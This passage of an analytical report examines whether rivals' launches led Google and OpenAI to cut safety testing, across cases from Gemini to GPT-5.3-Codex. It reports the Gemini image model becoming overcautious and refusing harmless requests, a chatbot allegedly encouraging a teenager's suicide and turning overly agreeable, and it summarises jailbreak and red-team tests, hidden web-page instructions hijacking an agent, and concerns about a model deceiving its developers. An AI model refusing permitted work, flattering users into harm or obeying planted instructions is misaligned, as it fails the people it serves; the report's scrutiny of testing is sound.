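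Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave a more technical explanation. He said Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. A few prompts for popes or medieval Vikings would have revealed the first fault. Google's testers may have had too little time to try them, or may never have thought of them, in which case another month of the same tests would also have missed the fault. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

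The former employee in Fox Business's article, whose headline refers to "shortcuts" in the launch of Gemini, described the review of Bard. The article treats Gemini as Bard under a new name, and its account of Gennai passing the product up to leadership despite warnings matches what Bloomberg reported in 2023. So although the article seems to link Gemini's launch to ChatGPT, it doesn't show that Google skipped a review of the Gemini models or the image generator. It may not independently confirm the Bard story either, because the former employee could have been one of Bloomberg's 18 sources.

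The former employee did suggest a way that ChatGPT's surprise launch in 2022 could have weakened the review of products released much later. They said that after Google broke up the responsible innovation team and moved its work to other departments, risk assessment shifted from harm to users towards risk to the business. But they also blamed poor coordination and a culture of promoting employees for launching products, which was older than ChatGPT. The image generator fails the checks for surprise and for the reason, and there is no evidence that its release date moved.

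### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model when it came out in late March 2025, releasing it without a model card seemed to break several promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than existing ones, including the safety tests it had run. It made similar commitments to the G7 countries and at a summit in Seoul. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google said it had tested the model before release, with evaluations during development and further "assurance evaluations".

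Google's spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. If it did not do so for 2.5 Pro, there was less outside testing, which would matter much more than a late document. The lack of an answer doesn't show whether this happened.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, was less cautious, arguing that companies which can't keep their basic promises on safety and transparency are "clearly releasing models too quickly". But a company that finished every test might also publish the results late because it gave the write-up low priority or its lawyers wanted to review it again.

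Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Readers can tell from a late card that testing came before the release only if the card gives the test dates, and even then they have to trust those dates. Google did better in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on the tests under its safety framework, even though this launch was much bigger and included Google Search on the first day. Competition had not eased by then, so it can't fully explain the spring delay.

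The Gemini 2.5 Pro case therefore passes none of the four checks on this evidence. Nolan and Kahn don't identify a rival launch that surprised Google or an earlier plan for the release date. Google says it did the tests, and no insider has publicly blamed a competitor for the missing model card.

### Why OpenAI kept testing GPT-4

While Google was hurrying to answer ChatGPT, OpenAI had a much better model that it wasn't selling. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about three months before the release of ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. OpenAI could have launched GPT-4 as soon as ChatGPT became famous, but it waited until 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it spent about six months between training and launch on safety research, risk assessment and improvements.

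More than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to chemistry, helped test GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and make up fewer facts. ChatGPT's success also helped, because OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve GPT-4.

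OpenAI said it took so long partly because it worried that a race would lower safety standards. That worry also led it to ask forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the pace of the industry. They predicted that the industry would accelerate less if OpenAI launched GPT-4 more quietly or delayed it by a further six months, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

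During the wait, some members of the public were also using an early version of GPT-4, which had been running in Microsoft's new Bing since February. Microsoft confirmed this when GPT-4 came out. The six months also covered many versions of the model. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release, although it had tested similar versions earlier.

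Even so, GPT-4 is a good counterexample to the idea that commercial excitement always leads a company to cut its testing. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of surprise launches, because OpenAI was in the lead and no rival had just surprised it. Both the testing model and the "Researcher's Dilemma" predict that such a company will wait longer. A company that had fallen behind and still kept to its testing plan would be a stronger counterexample. Google's leaders defended a similar approach in early December 2022, but they declared the code red before the end of the month.

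## Did DeepSeek R1 shorten testing at American companies?

OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025. OpenAI had announced its schedule before R1 came out and kept to it, though many people took o3-mini for a hurried response. R1 more plausibly sped up the launch of deep research, a tool OpenAI released two days after o3-mini.

### What was unexpected about R1?

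R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had offered such models since September 2024, and its best was o1. When DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January, it claimed that the model performed as well as o1. It also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone use or sell them.

R1 was also much cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. OpenAI charged developers $15 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to o1 and $60 per million it generated, according to VentureBeat. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much.

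Rivals had some warning of R1. DeepSeek had launched a preview of it in November 2024, as Verdict noted, and in December had released V3, the model it built R1 on. The best-known figure about R1, a training cost of about $6 million, is the cost of the computing power for V3. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, pointed out that this leaves out much of the cost of development. It also reported that several analysts thought adding reasoning to V3 was fairly straightforward, because OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the method worked. Anyone following DeepSeek closely could have expected a reasoning model from it in early 2025, though perhaps not such a good one at that price.

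The public reaction was harder to foresee and took a week to build. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's store over the weekend of 25 January. The following Monday, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. Goldman (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that DeepSeek had "shocked the world".

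As with ChatGPT, R1's popularity alarmed people more than its technology did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price". That suggests the price surprised him, but OpenAI has not published what it had expected from DeepSeek. R1 therefore only partly passes the first check.

### Did OpenAI bring o3-mini forward?

The claim that R1 shortened testing at American companies comes from Wired. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) repeated it on the day o3-mini launched, reporting that OpenAI had moved up the model's release date in response to R1. The Center for AI Safety also described o3-mini as OpenAI's response to R1.

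Altman had seemed to promise something like this on the evening of 27 January, when he wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases" (bring them forward), as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He did not name any products, and he added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue its research plans, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

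The two companies' dates look like this:

| Date | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | | Previews R1 |
| 20 December | Previews o3 and o3-mini, with o3-mini due around the end of January | |
| 4 January 2025 | Opens a near-final o3-mini to outside attackers | |
| 17 January | Altman: version final, release in about two weeks | |
| 20 January | | Releases R1 |
| 27 January | Altman: "we will pull up some releases" | R1 sets off a fall in AI shares |
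| 31 January | Releases o3-mini | |
| 2 February | Launches deep research for its highest-paying users | |
| 25 February | Opens deep research to more users and publishes its system card | |

When OpenAI previewed o3-mini, Quartz reported that the company planned to release it at the end of January. On 17 January, Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model, and wrote that OpenAI had "now finalized a version" and planned to release it in "~a couple of weeks", as Windows Central quoted him. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* also reported this. OpenAI released the model on 31 January, 14 days after Altman's post, and so met both of its public targets. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, written shortly before the release, predicted the right week largely from OpenAI's statements.

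Wired's claim could still be true, because both targets were vague. If OpenAI had privately settled on 5 February, for example, R1 could have brought o3-mini's launch forward by five days, but probably not by much more. R1 came out three days after Altman called o3-mini final, and his promise to pull up releases came only four days before the launch. As in the testing model described earlier, a rival's launch this late can hardly shorten testing.

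OpenAI may also have been in a hurry before R1. SiliconANGLE, again citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had deployed o1 on software not designed for commercial use and had given up some "experimental rigor" for speed. The deployment was in 2024, before DeepSeek had fully released a reasoning model.

### How much testing did o3-mini get?

The o3-mini system card describes a fairly full set of tests. OpenAI rated the model medium risk for persuasion, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomy, and low risk for cyberattacks. It was the first OpenAI model rated medium risk for autonomy, mainly because it was better at coding and research engineering.

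Some of the tests relied on people and took time. Seven biology experts spent a week using a version of the model that rarely refused. Ten radiological and nuclear experts held 123 conversations with it and at first rated eight high risk, but other experts reviewed those eight and lowered all the ratings. From 4 January, OpenAI also let people try to jailbreak a near-final version on a public site run by the company Gray Swan. On average, 3.6% of a user's attacks succeeded, about the same as for GPT-4o (4.0%) but nearly twice the rate for o1 (1.9%).

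Those attackers got access 27 days before the release. OpenAI ran its red-teaming and two persuasion tests on the near-final version of o3-mini, and all the other tests on the final one. This was an improvement on o1, whose system card was criticized for relying on an older version. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) said it had assessed o3-mini with the same approach as o1. OpenAI has not published its original test plan, but there is no sign that it dropped a test after R1.

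OpenAI also invited outside researchers to apply for early access. The blogger Simon Willison recorded the invitation and its 10 January deadline in his live notes on the December preview. According to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, the programme supplemented the company's formal testing.

One of the chosen teams came from Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain. The team used its own software, ASTRAL, to write 10,080 prompts that a safe model should refuse or handle with care (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). ASTRAL combined 14 topics, such as terrorism and self-harm, with six writing styles and five ways of persuading the model, and drew on recent news for many of the prompts. An older OpenAI model then judged o3-mini's answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer it marked as unsafe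 or unclear.

The researchers confirmed 87 unsafe answers, or 0.9% of the total. Of these, 33 concerned politics and other controversial topics, where people can reasonably disagree about what is unsafe. As an example, they cited an answer defending civilian use of firearms, which might bother readers in Spain more than readers elsewhere.

The low rate is partly due to a filter. OpenAI's system blocked 4,491 of the prompts, apparently before they reached the model, and the researchers counted these as safe. Of the answers to the other 5,589 prompts, 1.6% were unsafe. The researchers didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the filter for ordinary users, and recommended running the blocked prompts again if it didn't.

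OpenAI had little time to act on this advice. The team ran its first prompts on 21 January, four days after Altman had called the model final, and its last on 29 January, two days before the release. But R1 didn't cause this tight schedule, because OpenAI had set the application deadline and the rough release date in December.

### Was o3-mini safer than R1?

The same team, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, then put 1,260 of their prompts to both models in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. They confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.2%) and 151 from R1 (12%). R1 did worst on prompts about financial and property crime.

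The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference between the models themselves. OpenAI's filter blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts, while the researchers ran R1 on their own server without a comparable filter. Leaving out the blocked prompts raises o3-mini's rate to 2.2%, but this isn't a fair comparison with R1 either, because the filter presumably stopped the most blatant requests. The researchers, who called their results preliminary, also couldn't run the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They instead used a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They didn't check the answers that the software had marked as safe, so they may have missed unsafe ones from both models.

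Even a perfect comparison would not show whether R1 shortened the testing of o3-mini. A developer can test a model for months and still release it even though it answers dangerous questions, especially if the developer doesn't consider refusals important. The comparison also adds no new evidence about o3-mini, because the model's 15 unsafe answers are among the 87 from the first study.

### Did R1 hasten deep research?

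OpenAI launched deep research on Sunday 2 February, six days after Altman promised to bring some releases forward. The tool searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of o3, the larger model that OpenAI had previewed in December but not yet released. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it.

OpenAI launched deep research without a system card, although it had published one for o3-mini two days before. The day after the launch, the company added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025), saying that it had carried out "rigorous safety testing, preparedness evaluations, and governance reviews", had rated the model medium risk, and would publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers to its cheaper Plus plan. It published the card and gave those subscribers access on 25 February, 23 days after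 the launch.

The Center for AI Safety argued that the missing card appeared to break OpenAI's voluntary commitment to publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. OpenAI evidently thought the commitment did not cover a release to Pro users alone. The blog post *We're in Deep Research* rejected this distinction because anyone willing to pay $200 could use the tool. It also quoted Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who wondered whether the company had run automated tests but no red-teaming before the launch.

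According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company finished its safety tests and internal reviews before releasing the tool to Pro users. These included extra work on web browsing risks, such as hidden instructions on a web page that might take control of the tool. OpenAI then did "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" before it widened access. It had announced on launch day that more testing would follow, so the later tests were probably part of a planned gradual release. But Pro users had the tool before those tests were complete.

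The ratings give some reason to care about the delay. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), the summary page for the same document, lists medium risk in all four categories, including cyberattacks, where o3-mini had scored low. The public had access to a more capable system than o3-mini for more than three weeks before OpenAI published the evidence that it was safe enough to release.

The Washington Times (2025) called deep research "OpenAI's answer" to DeepSeek. *We’re in Deep Research* said the obvious impression was that OpenAI had rushed the launch to change the conversation after R1, but stressed that nobody had confirmed it. Altman's promise makes the idea plausible, since deep research was one of OpenAI's first releases after he made it, and a strong new product was a good way to draw attention away from DeepSeek.

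On the other hand, OpenAI clearly did not invent the tool in response to R1. Isa Fulford, one of its leaders, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that the idea went back about a year and that she had used the model for months. She and Altman were in Japan for the launch, so their travel plans may have influenced the date. OpenAI had also shown the tool to officials in Washington some days before the launch, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. This suggests the product was nearly ready when R1 attracted wide attention, although a company can arrange a demonstration quickly.

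The second check remains open because there is no earlier launch date to compare. The third is doubtful, because the only clear change is that the card came late, and OpenAI maintains that it tested the tool before launch. On the fourth, Altman's public promise is suggestive, but no one involved has said that deep research was one of the releases he had in mind.

R1 had more time to affect the full version of o3. In December, OpenAI planned to launch it shortly after o3-mini, but released it on 16 April, almost eleven weeks after o3-mini. So if R1 sped up the launch at all, other factors delayed it more. TechBriefly (2025) summarised press reports that OpenAI had cut the time for testing o3. It linked the rush to competition, especially from open models such as DeepSeek's, but didn't make clear whether the testers themselves gave this explanation.

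### Price, openness and visible reasoning

R1 seems to have affected what OpenAI offered more than how long it tested. The clearest example is visible reasoning. R1 showed users its full chain of thought, while OpenAI showed only summaries, partly to stop competitors from training models on the full text. In a public question-and-answer session on the day o3-mini was released, Altman said that OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version and credited R1 for the change of mind. The evidence on testing includes no similar statement from a named decision-maker.

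If anything, such a change gives testers more to do. Deep research uses a second model to summarise its reasoning for users, and OpenAI had to test that model for safety too.

The evidence on openness is more mixed. In the same session, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). By the start of April, the company had announced plans for an open-weight model. DeepSeek looked like the obvious cause, but industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that other factors probably mattered too, such as business customers' demand for models they could adapt. An open model calls for more careful testing before release because the developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

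The timing suggests that OpenAI may have become more generous on price and access because DeepSeek was giving a similar model away. Altman promised o3-mini to free users on about 23 January, three days after R1, and it became the first reasoning model they could use in ChatGPT. On 26 January, he said that Plus subscribers would get 100 messages a day, but the limit was 150 when the model launched five days later. However, OpenAI had designed o3-mini as a cheap model well before R1, and it presented the low price as part of a long trend. None of these changes required less testing, though wider access means that a fault the testers missed will reach more people.

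### What did Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do?

All four companies released major models within three months of R1. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February without a system card. A week later, Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users read its reasoning, and published a system card the same day. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, about three weeks before its model card. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights on 5 April.

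AI companies were releasing models every few months anyway, so these launches don't show that R1 started a rush, even though they fit that explanation. The differences between the four are at least as striking as the similarities. Anthropic published its card on time, which would be odd if R1 had pushed all of the companies to cut corners on safety documents. The missing cards at xAI and Google are also weak evidence of reduced testing.

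The release dates alone don't show that any company changed its plans, dropped a test or reacted to R1, so the second, third and fourth checks remain unmet for all four companies.

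## Have companies rushed launches to meet rivals' expected ones?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date two months earlier, but some OpenAI employees said the company had still rushed its safety tests, and a member of the testing team partly agreed.

OpenAI has since released two other models close to a rival's launch. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3, and GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Competition probably affected the timing of both, but there is little evidence that it shortened their testing.

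### One week of tests for GPT-4o

The best account of GPT-4o's testing is a Washington Post report from the summer of 2024. Three people told the Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The tests were for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big chance to use these tests, and testers finished them in one week, despite complaints from employees.

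OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post anonymously that one week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

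The preparedness team had expected the problem. In April, its representative and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

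These preparations make the single week less alarming than it sounds. Extra testers can make up for some lost days, as in the testing model described earlier, but they can't do much to help the people who have to analyse the results. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time for that analysis. The fallback plan protected the launch date as well as the public, because after a bad result OpenAI would have released a different version on the same date.

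The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. Outside red teamers had been working on versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI also held back some of the model's audio and video features for more safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treated the delay to the voice feature as another sign of haste, since many users had expected it at launch. OpenAI may well have announced the feature too early, but the delay gave it more testing.

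Some of the best-known criticism from former employees provides little evidence about the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company's general priorities. William Saunders, a research engineer, said OpenAI had rushed safety work to meet shipping dates, but he left in February, three months before the launch. If he was right, OpenAI was already rushing safety work before Google's conference could have been the reason.

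The Post's report is strong evidence that OpenAI compressed the tests, because the critics and the preparedness team agree that it did. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. The Post didn't mention Google's conference, and none of the people it quoted said that OpenAI had moved the launch date. OpenAI could also have compressed the tests because engineers finished the model late and the launch date stayed the same.

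### What the lawsuits allege about Google

The claim that Altman moved the date to beat Google comes from lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market, according to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025).

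In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, they say, but Altman brought the launch forward to the day before Google's event. No court has ruled on these allegations, and they go well beyond what the Post reported:

| Allegation | What the Post reported |
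|---|---|
| OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024 | Leaders set a May date; no mention of an earlier plan |
| Altman chose 13 May to get ahead of Google | No mention of Google's event |
| OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week | The tests for catastrophic risks took one week; no mention of how long OpenAI had planned for them |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming | Employees complained; no mention of Altman overruling them |

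The Raines cite no document or witness where they allege that the date moved, though they may have evidence that they have not yet made public.

Other families have since alleged, in almost the same words as the Raines, that Altman "personally overruled" his safety team. The allegation appears in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the mother of a 24-year-old web developer filed in June 2026. These complaints add little evidence, because they seem to draw on the Raines' complaint or on the same press reports.

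The Carrier complaint also contains some misleading evidence. It quotes a tester who called the cut in testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster" as if the tester meant GPT-4o, but the quotations come from an April 2025 Financial Times article about a later model, o3. The complaint then contrasts GPT-4o's one week, which covered only one set of tests, with more than six months for GPT-4, which included safety research and repeated improvements to the model.

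Better evidence could come from sworn testimony, which several former OpenAI leaders gave in the spring of 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the Carrier complaint, which relies on press coverage of the trial, Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that he had launched GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. If accurate, this testimony supports the claim that OpenAI sometimes bypassed safety reviews. The testimony quoted in the complaint doesn't cover GPT-4o's launch date, though Murati would be well placed to explain it because she took part in the talks about the fallback plan.

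### Would more testing have prevented the harm?

Whatever OpenAI's reason for hurrying, the families also have to show that hurried testing contributed to the deaths. The one-week tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Even months of these tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager over hundreds of conversations.

The Raines also allege that the early launch forced OpenAI to cut short its work on the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. They say the rules contradicted each other as a result, because ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also had to assume that users meant well and could not ask them to clarify what they wanted. If the Raines' lawyers describe the rules correctly, more time might have exposed the conflict.

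The Carrier complaint gives a partly different account. It describes ChatGPT's replies as appropriate throughout 2024 and attributes the chatbot's more flattering, companion-like behavior to later updates. OpenAI withdrew one such update in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable. If the updates caused the harm, their testing matters more than the testing before May 2024, and Google's conference was unrelated to those updates.

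In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), did not address the launch date or the length of testing. Times of AI reported that OpenAI had also argued that GPT-4o went through extensive mental health evaluations before its launch. That would answer the more relevant charge, but the report gives no details of the evaluations.

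### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 of the California lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In August, he approved the lawyers who will lead the families' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

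By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the strict rules on defective products.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight complaints as mainly about false claims of safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next without enough testing. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are not the result of eight independent investigations.

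The lawsuits could still settle the question of Google's role. The families can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal documents. A launch calendar from early 2024 would show whether the date moved, and messages between Altman and his staff might show why. For now, GPT-4o fails the first check, because OpenAI knew when Google's event was. The third check, that testing shrank, is well supported, at least for tests of catastrophic risks. The second and fourth rest on the families' allegations and the suggestive timing of OpenAI's launch, one day before Google's event.

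### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Rivals had good reason to expect a new Gemini model that autumn, but perhaps not such a strong one. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that some observers thought Google's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had caught OpenAI off guard.

On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He delayed other projects, including advertising, to put more people and computing power into improving ChatGPT. According to Goldman, Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release this model, GPT-5.2, later in December but had moved the release up to 9 December because of competition. OpenAI released it on 11 December,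 less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct response to Gemini 3. She said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been working on the model for many months.

Simo is a named executive who spoke in public, while The Verge relied on unnamed sources. But she had a clear interest in making the launch look unhurried. Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can work on a model for months and then move its release up by a week or two. Even if the release was originally planned for December 31, OpenAI moved it up by no more than 20 days.

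OpenAI also said that some business customers, including the software companies Notion and Box, had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". Kahn pointed out that the model must therefore have existed before the code red. It is less clear whether it existed before Google released Gemini 3. Three weeks of testing would have begun around 20 November, two days after that release, while four weeks would have begun around 13 November, five days before it. In either case, these customers were testing how well the model did their work, not whether it was dangerous.

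The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for a later release and that executives had overruled them. This resembles the GPT-4o story, but the employees reportedly wanted the time to make the model better. That may have included making it safer, but the Journal did not report that.

The system card for GPT-5.2 shows no obvious cut in safety testing either. OpenAI published it on the day of the release, as an update to the GPT-5 card, and described largely the same approach to safety as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The card lists the tests OpenAI ran and the model's scores, but not how long the tests took or whether OpenAI had planned more. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that "the safety protocols have been followed". But OpenAI could have followed them in a hurry, as its preparedness team says it did with GPT-4o.

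Competition with Google probably led OpenAI to launch GPT-5.2 earlier, so the case has partial support on the first check and fair support on the second. It fails the third for lack of evidence. No tester has publicly complained about GPT-5.2, though several did about GPT-4o.

### Two launches within minutes

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work. The releases came "within minutes of each other", according to the Oxford e-Research Centre's *MondAI Roundup* (2026). TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to release at 10 a.m. California time, but Anthropic moved its release 15 minutes earlier. The Oxford summary is consistent with this but doesn't confirm which company changed its release time or why.

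The companies may not have known much about each other's models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) noted that Anthropic's announcement compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2, the older OpenAI model. Anthropic could have known when OpenAI would launch without having any test scores for the new model.

Launching a few minutes earlier to beat a rival need not shorten testing. By the morning of a launch, a company has normally chosen the final version of the model and approved its release, and only has to publish the announcement and switch on access. Even if testers worked until the last moment, losing 15 minutes would hardly matter. In the earlier invented example, a company that tests for 39 days still faces an expected harm of $20 million at release, and stopping 15 minutes early would add about $20,000.

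The choice of day could matter much more. If either company had planned to launch in late February and moved to the 5th to match its rival, it might have lost weeks of testing. There is no public evidence that either company did this, and OpenAI had another reason to launch that week, since it was about to advertise its Codex app during the Super Bowl on 8 February.

OpenAI also gave a reason its development might have sped up without pressure from Anthropic. Its engineers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and diagnose test results. If this also saved time on safety testing, OpenAI could have done as much testing in a shorter period, but it would have relied partly on the model being tested, which carries its own risks.

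### Did OpenAI break California's law?

A few days after the launch, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a California law, SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Fortune reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. It said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

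OpenAI replied that it had followed its framework and was confident it had complied with the law. It considered the extra safeguards necessary only for a model that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

This ambiguity makes OpenAI's position weaker than a flat denial would suggest. OpenAI writes its own rules, so it could have removed the unclear sentence before the launch, and explaining it only after a complaint looks convenient. But an advocacy group's accusation is not a legal ruling, and the dispute is about which safeguards the model needed, not how long OpenAI tested it. OpenAI might have fixed the wording if it had been less rushed, but nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic's launch was the reason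 it didn't.

### What difference does a known date make?

In the testing model described earlier, a rival could launch on any day. A company that knows the launch date faces a deadline instead, which can shorten testing much more.

With the same invented numbers, a company without a rival tests for 39 days, at a total cost of about $98 million in remaining harm and lost sales. If the company knows exactly when a rival will launch and would lose another $400 million by coming second, testing for 39 days and launching second brings its total cost to $498 million. Testing for only 8 days and launching just before the rival brings it to about $465 million. So the company would rather cut its testing to 8 days than come second, even though the remaining harm rises from $20 million to $449 million. If it had 7 days or less to test before the rival's launch, it would do better to finish its tests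 and launch second.

When the rival had a 0.5% chance of launching each day, the company gave up only 7 days of testing. The comparison is not quite fair, because here the rival is certain to launch. The loss of 400 is also far too high if launching first gains the company only a day of headlines. If the loss from coming second is only 40, the company will test for at least 25 days. If the rival's date falls after the company would have finished anyway, it has no effect.

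Knowing the date also gives a company time to prepare. OpenAI's preparedness team could hold dry runs and book evaluators for GPT-4o because it knew in April that the schedule would be tight. A company that learns of a rival's launch on the day can't prepare this way, but it also has one less reason to hurry, because it can no longer launch first. After Gemini 3 came out, for example, OpenAI could only shorten the time it spent behind Google.

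The three cases fit this reasoning, since there is good evidence of compressed tests only in the one where OpenAI could still launch before a rival's known date. But all three involve OpenAI, and former employees say it was already rushing safety work before GPT-4o, so the company's habits may explain the compressed tests as much as its rivals' launch dates do.

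## Has testing time fallen across the industry, and are rivals' launches the reason?

OpenAI probably gave its testers less time in 2025 than in 2023. But published figures show no steady fall in outside evaluators' testing time since late 2024. Nobody has measured how much of any change is due to rivals' launches. Such a study would need documented testing windows, which few launches have.

### What the Financial Times reported

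The main evidence of a cut is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They also said the tests were less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some evaluators had less than a week.

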